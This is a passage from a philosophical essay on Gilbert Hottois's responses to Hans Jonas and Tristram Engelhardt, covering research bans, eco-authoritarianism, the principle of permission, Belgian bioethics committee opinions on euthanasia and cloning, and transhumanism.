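Hottois expected Jonas's ethics to have drastic effects on science. He wrote that governments with a fixed idea of human nature and a method for finding threats to it would have to ban large and advanced fields of research permanently or suspend them indefinitely. They would also have to use state power to enforce this.

Gérard Lebrun, a French philosopher who was influential in Brazil, went further and called Jonas a technophobe in a 1996 essay. He relied heavily on Sève, including Sève's chapter on fear in Hottois's 1993 collection. Lebrun argued that Jonas's imperative would paralyse technological work, and that we will need engineers to recycle waste and build cleaner engines. Oliveira rejects the label in *Para uma ethical turn da tecnologia* (2022). He points out that Jonas regarded technology as a human vocation and needed scientists to make the forecasts his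 method depends on. Jonas wanted restraint where technology threatened life.

Oliveira also writes that in a later book, *Technik, Medizin und Ethik* (1985), Jonas questioned whether the freedom of research is unconditional. Scientists often work with public money or for sponsors who expect a return, and some of what they make can escape their control. Jonas thought that scientists whose work has such effects can't claim the immunity of someone who is only thinking. A scientist exercises responsibility negatively by abandoning a dangerous project and positively by pursuing one that promotes life.

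This answers the charge of technophobia, and Jonas seems right that other people's interests can limit a right to do research. It does less to answer Hottois, who wanted to know who would impose the limits and for how long. Oliveira says the limits should be voluntary and come from within technological practice. Yet he also quotes Jonas's call for "extratechnological" control over the rapid advance of technology, and in a sentence Dinneen quotes, Jonas wants the solution "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". Hottois's complaint about indefinite moratoria therefore stands. A government can justify stopping a line of research for a time by naming the danger and saying what evidence would allow the work to resume. But if the ban protects an essence of humanity that no evidence could affect, researchers have no way to show that it should end.

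### Democracy and tyranny

Hottois thought the search for a foundation was dangerous in politics. He suggested that Jonas wanted a foundation both to persuade political leaders to act and to make their decisions legitimate without further justification. The resulting policies would look paternalistic or even totalitarian to ordinary citizens, but the leaders could answer that they knew what was good for humanity. Hottois added that Jonas addressed an elite rather than the people, and encouraged distrust of democracy, pluralism, tolerance and public debate. In the other 1993 collection, Hans Achterhuis similarly asked whether fear would produce responsible citizens or only an ecologist-king with subjects.

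Much in *The Imperative of Responsibility* supports this. Jonas compared capitalism and Marxism as responses to the ecological danger and thought that a Marxism without utopian hopes might do better, since it could demand frugality and impose unpopular measures. He asked how an elite able to take responsibility for the future could arise and get power. He also discussed a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" and the possible need for what Plato called a noble lie. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside concluded that Jonas's reasoning leads to eco-authoritarianism, the view that only an undemocratic government can protect the environment. Most people find the science difficult and don't want to consume less, so on Jonas's assumptions somebody has to decide for them.

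Dinneen reads the same passages as warnings. He thinks Jonas applied the heuristics of fear to politics, describing a tyranny so that people would change their habits while they were still free to. Jonas also hoped that the "grim truth" might inspire the many as well as the few, in which case nobody would have to lie to them. Franzini Tibaldeo agrees that the remarks were a provocation and that Jonas mentioned eco-tyranny as something to avoid.

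They are probably right about what Jonas hoped for. But Jonas warned against tyranny and still recommended it as the lesser evil. Semdé (2009), in *Éthique et politique chez Hans Jonas*, cites a later text, published in French as *Pour une éthique du futur*, in which Jonas says that tyranny would always be preferable to disaster and that he would morally approve of it if those were the alternatives. Jonas was willing to accept a "pause" in freedom if physical survival required it. Semdé asks how long the pause would last. He also finds it odd that Jonas would suspend freedom for the sake of responsibility, since Jonas thought responsibility was impossible without freedom.

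If the only alternative really were extinction, many people would accept a temporary tyranny, and Jonas's statement would not be very shocking. But it is hard to know whether we are in that situation. Coronel Tarancón compares it to that of a patient with gangrene. It is sensible to let a doctor amputate the foot to save the leg, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the patient loses the foot for nothing. Citizens can't seek a second opinion, as a patient can, when their government has suspended public debate. A rule that gives priority to pessimistic forecasts also makes it easier for leaders to declare an emergency. A lost democracy may be hard to recover, so the argument from irreversible harm applies to tyranny as well.

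Coronel Tarancón still thinks strong public authority is necessary, because he believes that continuing as we are guarantees an ecological catastrophe. He distinguishes it from authoritarianism and mentions citizens' assemblies, selection by lot and rotation of offices as safeguards. Semdé looks to Jürgen Habermas's deliberative democracy, in which citizens settle policy through public argument. He notes that green parties grew up in democracies, and that ten candidates in the 2007 French presidential campaign signed an environmental pact. Signing a pact does not enact policy, and democracies have often been slow to act, as Jonas feared. But these proposals show that someone can take Jonas's warnings seriously without accepting his remarks on tyranny. Hottois's objection is therefore partly right. Jonas was not an enthusiast for dictatorship, but he did not adequately explain who may declare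 the emergency or how citizens could end it.

Hottois did not want to dismiss Jonas's warnings. At the end of the article, he says that Jonas's criticisms are certainly not all mistaken or exaggerated, and that only the desire for an absolute foundation is "abusive". This fits his political argument, because leaders who admit they might be wrong have to keep listening to other people. Hottois could therefore accept many restrictions on technology, as long as people could still argue about them.

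### Huxley and Stapledon

In the 2010 lecture, Hottois returned to Jonas's use of *Brave New World*. He had learned from science fiction since childhood and did not mind other philosophers doing the same, but he complained that most of them knew only *Frankenstein*, *Brave New World* and *1984*. Jonas praised the genre for its well-informed thought experiments and then used Huxley to show what we must prevent. Francis Fukuyama, the American political theorist, later wrote a book arguing that Huxley was right.

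Engelhardt had read more widely in science fiction than Jonas. Besides Huxley, he cited Arthur C. Clarke, Kurt Vonnegut and above all Olaf Stapledon, whose novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows a long succession of human species over some two billion years. Engelhardt, who thought that secular morality rests on consent, concluded from the novel that nothing about human nature is sacrosanct in general secular terms, and that people are free to reshape it if they act prudently and benevolently and with others who consent. Hottois says that Jonas used science fiction to close off possible futures, while Engelhardt used it to open them. Hottois clearly prefers Engelhardt's approach.

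His preference had a practical side. From the late 1990s the European Union required ethical review of the research projects it funded. Reviewers had to consider each project's methods, aims and possible unintended uses. Hottois recalls much discussion of unintended uses while the advice to the European Commission was being drafted. He thought people in such debates already relied on imagined futures, usually without saying so, and that these futures were often crude and one-sided.

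Stapledon's novel does not show that any particular change to human beings would be good, just as Huxley's does not show that his dystopia is likely. But a reviewer who had read both would have more possibilities to consider, including benefits that a ban might prevent. Jonas would still want the reviewer to ask which of these futures people could reverse if they turned out badly.

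## What did Hottois accept and refuse in Engelhardt's secular bioethics?

Engelhardt was open to Stapledon's many human species because of his view of moral authority. He asked who is entitled to settle a dispute between people who share few premises.

### From disagreement to permission

Suppose a Jehovah's Witness needs an operation but refuses a blood transfusion, and her surgeon thinks the refusal is absurd. They can't settle the matter by appealing to God's command, because they understand it differently. The surgeon could try to prove by reason that a longer life matters more than obedience to scripture, but Engelhardt, as quoted in Bourguet's *Miserias del formalismo ético*, replies that any such proof "itself presupposes a moral viewpoint". Sedating her and giving her the blood would end the argument, but it would give her no reason to think the surgeon had the right to do it.

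Engelhardt concluded that only agreement is left. The patient can permit an operation without blood, and the surgeon can perform it or decline. Under Engelhardt's principle of permission, whatever they settle on binds them because they both permitted it. Madrid (2014), in *La bioética de Tristram Engelhardt*, points out that the principle requires only that moral strangers have different moral or metaphysical commitments; they may still understand each other. Madrid also quotes Marie-Hélène Parizeau's chapter in Hottois's 1993 collection, which describes Engelhardt's ethics as a way of resolving conflicts without violence.

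The principle permits a great deal. Engelhardt held that, in secular terms, killing is neither good nor bad in itself, and that the wrong lies in using force on someone who has not consented. People who kill themselves do consent, so secular morality cannot condemn them. According to Bourguet, Engelhardt also thought that reason cannot justify a ban on selling organs or even on voluntary slavery.

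Engelhardt did not think people could live well on permission alone, and he expected them to find a fuller morality in communities they joined freely. The staff and patients of a Catholic hospital, for example, can follow a detailed moral code that nobody may impose on the whole country. Engelhardt, who grew up Catholic and became Orthodox, called the failure to find a secular morality with real content the fundamental catastrophe of contemporary culture.

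Madrid finds this inconsistent, because Engelhardt's religion includes a universal moral law while his philosophy says that no such law can bind everyone. But someone can consistently believe in a law without being able to prove it to outsiders. The claim that permission itself has no moral content is harder to defend, since relying on permission assumes that people should prefer peace to force. Engelhardt answered that anyone who attacks the innocent leaves the community in which blame and praise make sense, and so cannot complain when others resist. But a strong enough attacker might not mind losing a place in that community or the right to complain.

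The French philosopher Fagot-Largeault (2005), in *Mouvement bioéthique contemporain et conceptions de l'homme*, recalls asking Engelhardt how he could be a "postmodern" Kantian. Engelhardt replied that he had given up the universality of human reason. She thinks he kept Kant's good will, and she objects that for Kant a good will is the same thing as a rational will. She suggests that the position may be tenable if reason has become collective, something people exercise together and no individual fully possesses.

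### Persons and human beings

Only some beings can give permission, and Engelhardt called them persons. They are conscious of themselves, rational, free to choose and capable of moral concern. "Human", by contrast, is a biological term. A human embryo is not a person in this sense, but a rational alien would be.

In *La technoscience*, a lecture on technophobia and technophilia, Hottois quotes a long passage from the 1996 edition in which Engelhardt applies this distinction to the future. The lecture is undated, but Hottois cites a magazine from October 1999 and looks back on the last months of the twentieth century, so he probably gave it in 2000 or soon after. In the passage, Engelhardt describes a distance between us as persons and us as humans. A person can examine the human body, find it unsatisfactory and plan to change it. Engelhardt thinks major changes are inevitable in the long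 run if we remain free and technologically progressive. He also sees no reason to expect only one species to descend from ours, since some groups will want to adapt to new environments and others will refuse.

Jonas and Engelhardt both prized the capacity to choose one's purposes. Jonas thought this capacity gave us a duty to protect the human form in which it appeared, while Engelhardt thought it gave persons the right to alter that form, provided that everyone they alter consents.

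Bourguet argues that if a rule binds because all agree to it, somebody must first decide who "all" are, and they cannot settle this by agreement without already knowing whom to ask. He points out that people called suffrage universal while excluding women and black people. Embryos, infants and comatose patients cannot join the discussion, so their interests count only as the participants see them. Engelhardt's definition of a person answers the question of who counts, but many moral strangers reject that definition, and it cannot get its authority from their permission. This objection is more serious for Engelhardt's secular ethics than the charge about his religion. For Jonas, nobody has a clearer claim on us than a newborn, but in Engelhardt's secular morality the newborn depends on what persons decide to grant it.

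### Many human futures, with conditions

In the lecture, Hottois compares Engelhardt with Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of the 1950s who admired technology and wanted a culture that understood it. Simondon thought technology should rebuild our surroundings, while human beings should change only through culture. Hottois considers this a view from before biomedicine could act on the brain and the genome. He calls Engelhardt an "evolutionist technophile" because Engelhardt accepts that people may take over their own evolution.

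Hottois welcomes the variety this would bring. Communities could pursue different research for different ends, and humanity could branch like a bush, combining techniques and symbols freely. He says that without such ideas the species faces only physical annihilation in the medium or long term. This is overstated, since technology might also protect people who chose to stay as they are. But he is right that a purely symbolic response to mortality would not protect anyone from an asteroid.

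He also sees a danger for Engelhardt's own theory. Jean-François Lyotard, the French theorist of postmodernity, had observed that the "nature" that science masters includes the human nervous system, genetic code and language. Hottois infers that if technology can alter all of these, the autonomous person may turn out to be a fiction inherited from modern philosophy. Permission would then depend on something that technology could manufacture. For example, if a clinic could make its patients want whatever it sold, their consent would prove very little.

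Hottois therefore adds conditions. A postmodern world must first secure most of what modern thinkers hoped for, which humanity is still far from achieving. Its inhabitants should preserve the diversity they inherit, including living species, cultures and older techniques. They should reduce the suffering of all living things, so that suffering stops being "one of the main laboratories of the future". They must also prevent the strongest from destroying everyone who is different.

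The principle of permission supports part of the last condition because it forbids conquest, but it does not obviously forbid a company from buying out its rivals until nobody can refuse its terms. The other conditions go further beyond the principle. Animals cannot give or withhold permission, and the owners of the last forest where some beetle lives might all agree to clear it. Engelhardt could join a community devoted to saving the beetle, but he could not require outsiders to join or pay. Madrid calls the morality that binds moral strangers inevitably libertarian, and Hottois's conditions would almost certainly need public institutions with more power than a libertarian allows.

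Hottois needed values with some content, though he had rejected Jonas's attempt to base such values on nature. He appealed to the rational ideals of modernity, but added that nobody may use them to justify the domination of one particular version of reason. The lecture does not explain how people who disagree could adopt these ideals without a foundation. His work on ethics committees gives a partial answer.

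### Consensus in the Belgian committee

Hottois (2005), in *Le paradigme bioéthique*, an article with the same title as his 1990 book, examines the Belgian committee on which he sat from 1996 to 2010. Its founders balanced secular and Catholic members as well as left and right, and gave it human rights as its only philosophical reference. Members spoke for themselves and adopted each opinion by consensus, without voting on the final text. But the rules required the text to report the different views, and a member could attach an anonymous note.

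The committee issued 32 opinions between 1997 and 2004. Seven were unanimous or nearly so, and none of these dealt with the status of the embryo or the end of life. At least five others were deeply divided. Members agreed mostly on technical matters and broad principles such as equal access to care. The members reached near-unanimity on fertility clinics only by limiting themselves to how well the clinics worked. They let the clinics decide whether to treat single women or homosexual couples, and did not ask whether in vitro fertilisation was legitimate, an omission that one member criticised in a note.

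Their first opinion, on euthanasia, shows what they could do without agreeing. They set out four positions, from decriminalisation to leaving the law unchanged. Most support went to a compromise that kept the prohibition but let doctors perform euthanasia under strict conditions, after consulting the care team, the family and an outsider named by the local ethics committee. It later inspired the Belgian law.

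Hottois distinguishes this procedure from that of the European group on which he also served. The European members looked for conclusions they could all sign, and only one of the twelve opinions he studied contains an individual reservation. They agreed, for instance, to allow research on surplus embryos, which some members wanted to ban, but not the creation of embryos for research, which others wanted to permit. Hottois argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about through the same kind of pragmatic consensus, among people with very different religions and philosophies. He thought a good committee would combine the European group's practical agreements with the Belgian practice of recording dissent.

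Bourguet distrusts this approach. He says of the French national committee that an opinion containing two contradictory opinions is two opinions, and he asks what use an institution would be if it only reproduced public disagreement. Hottois reasonably answers that a parliament can still decide by majority, but the published disagreement reminds legislators that winning a vote doesn't prove the losers wrong. He also wanted committee members to argue with one another, since a committee that only lists opinions has no purpose.

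Hottois departs from Engelhardt in accepting that majorities may legislate on questions such as euthanasia. Under the principle of permission, a euthanasia law has doubtful moral authority over citizens who never agreed to it. Hottois admits that law always remains partly a matter of superior force, even in a democracy. He wants majorities to listen to minorities and keep the question open, but he doesn't require everyone's consent.

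### The cloning opinion

In 1999 the committee published an opinion on reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with the genes of an existing person. Its members agreed that nobody should authorise the procedure in the current state of science. They also agreed that if a clone were born anyway, it would be fully human, whatever the circumstances of its birth. Beyond this they held three opposed positions:

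| Position | What its supporters wanted | Their main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | A fundamental law with criminal penalties, never open to review | Sexual reproduction belongs to the unchanging structure of human life |
| Moratorium | A pause, preferably imposed by researchers on themselves, with a review after a few years | The case for a permanent ban is dogmatic and lacks evidence |
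| Legal ban for the foreseeable future | A firm law that later generations might revise | A clone would suffer in a society so far from accepting it |

Supporters of the permanent ban added that a clone would know it was the instrument of someone else's will. Supporters of the moratorium replied that parents also have ordinary children for selfish reasons, and that studies of children born through in vitro fertilisation had refuted similar fears. They thought the agreement that a clone would be fully human undermined the claim that cloning violates human dignity. But that doesn't quite follow, because a child conceived only to provide organs for a sibling would be fully human too, and we could still object to what the parents had done.

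Hottois criticizes the permanent ban, saying that its conception of law would suit a theocracy perfectly. He had made a related complaint about Jonas in a 1996 article, which Gnahy discusses in *Hottoisian Accompaniment of Technoscience*. Using Max Weber's distinction, Hottois argued that Jonas had presented an ethics of conviction, whose followers refuse to betray a principle, as if it were an ethics of responsibility, which attends to consequences.

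Jonas's argument about cloning fits this description badly, because it concerns what would happen to the clone. In *Technik, Medizin und Ethik* he defended a right to ignorance. Identical twins grow up together, so neither can look at the other to see how life will turn out. A clone would come later and know, or think it knew, too much about its prospects, and so would lose the freedom to discover itself. Supporters of the moratorium drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in time, arguing that a clone would differ from the original more than twins differ from each other. They may be right about the facts, but Jonas's worry remains, because people who wrongly believe their future is fixed may still live as if it were.

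Engelhardt's principle leads to a different result, because the parents and the clinic can consent. The clone's lack of consent is no special obstacle, since nobody consents to being conceived. Engelhardt would presumably have found even the committee's temporary ban hard to justify, unless the risk of injury to the child was reason enough.

The pragmatic consensus on cloning was useful while the technique remained dangerous, because all three groups could oppose it for the time being. If cloning became safe, a government could no longer use the agreement to decide what to do, and only the members' recorded disagreement would remain.

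### The biomedicine convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine tested how far such agreement could extend. Its defenders on the Belgian committee said it codified an existing minimal consensus among Europeans. Its critics said there was no such consensus, and Hottois thought the committee's division proved them right.

The convention bases its claim to universality on the Universal Declaration. Hottois reports the objection that the declaration protects people who have been born, and that it was deliberately written to take no position on abortion or euthanasia. The convention also covers embryos, foetuses and the human genome. Critics thought it placed too much weight on one conception of human dignity, derived from Christian tradition, and too little on individual liberty. They opposed its unqualified bans on treating inherited disease by altering reproductive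 cells, on creating embryos for research and on selecting a child's sex.

They also objected that the convention treats the right not to know about one's health as equal to the right to know. They would respect a patient's refusal of information but not encourage it, because ignorance leaves power with the experts. This conflicts with the spirit of Jonas's argument about clones, although a patient who learns about a treatable illness can act on it, while a clone who studies the original's life may learn only what to expect.

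People could support the Universal Declaration for different reasons, but the Belgian members disagreed about several of the convention's rules as well as the reasons for them, so they had no pragmatic consensus on those points. They did agree on informed consent, privacy and fair access to care. When Hottois wrote, Belgium had not signed or ratified the convention, but it was passing laws that would allow it to sign with reservations.

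### The best bet

Late in life, Hottois returned to the question of humanity's distant future in *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (2017). Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing. Missa quotes Hottois's judgement in the book that ethically aware modification of human beings is, in the long term, "the best bet" for the species and its descendants. Missa therefore considers Hottois a transhumanist, while Deprez, in *Humain, transhumain*, notes that Hottois never calls himself one in the book. Jonas had ruled out any bet that put humanity at stake, but Hottois thought that over millions of years, leaving the species as it is would also be a gamble.

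Hottois's later view keeps much of Engelhardt's bioethics. According to Loute (2026), in *Critique de l'éthique au futur*, Hottois distinguishes a transhumanist morality, which recommends endless improvement, from a "metamorality" that puts individual freedom first, so people may decline to improve themselves. Deprez adds that Hottois seems to favour a politics that combines this freedom with concern about inequality, which answers one weakness of Engelhardt's principle of permission. But Deprez doubts that the freedom to decline would survive competition for jobs. If employers prefer applicants with enhanced memories, someone who freely refuses the treatment may be unemployable. Offering the enhancement to everyone would reduce the inequality but increase the pressure to accept.

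Loute's objection is about evidence. Hottois says little about actual devices because, he says, speculation about the latest inventions distracts philosophers from transhumanist ideas. Loute replies that companies and researchers make technological promises to attract money and influence policy, and that a philosopher who takes only the idea of an open future from these promises, without asking whether they are credible, helps to spread them. Loute also thinks Hottois relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could possibly provide. This conjecture makes the future look less open than Hottois says it is.

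Hottois can answer part of this. He knew that some transhumanist writing serves commercial interests, and he called continued improvement one hypothesis among several, including extinction and repeated collapse. But he also called it the best bet, a judgment that requires some idea of how likely each outcome is. He had recommended that every bioethics opinion start with an account of what scientists can actually do, as the Belgian opinion on cloning had.
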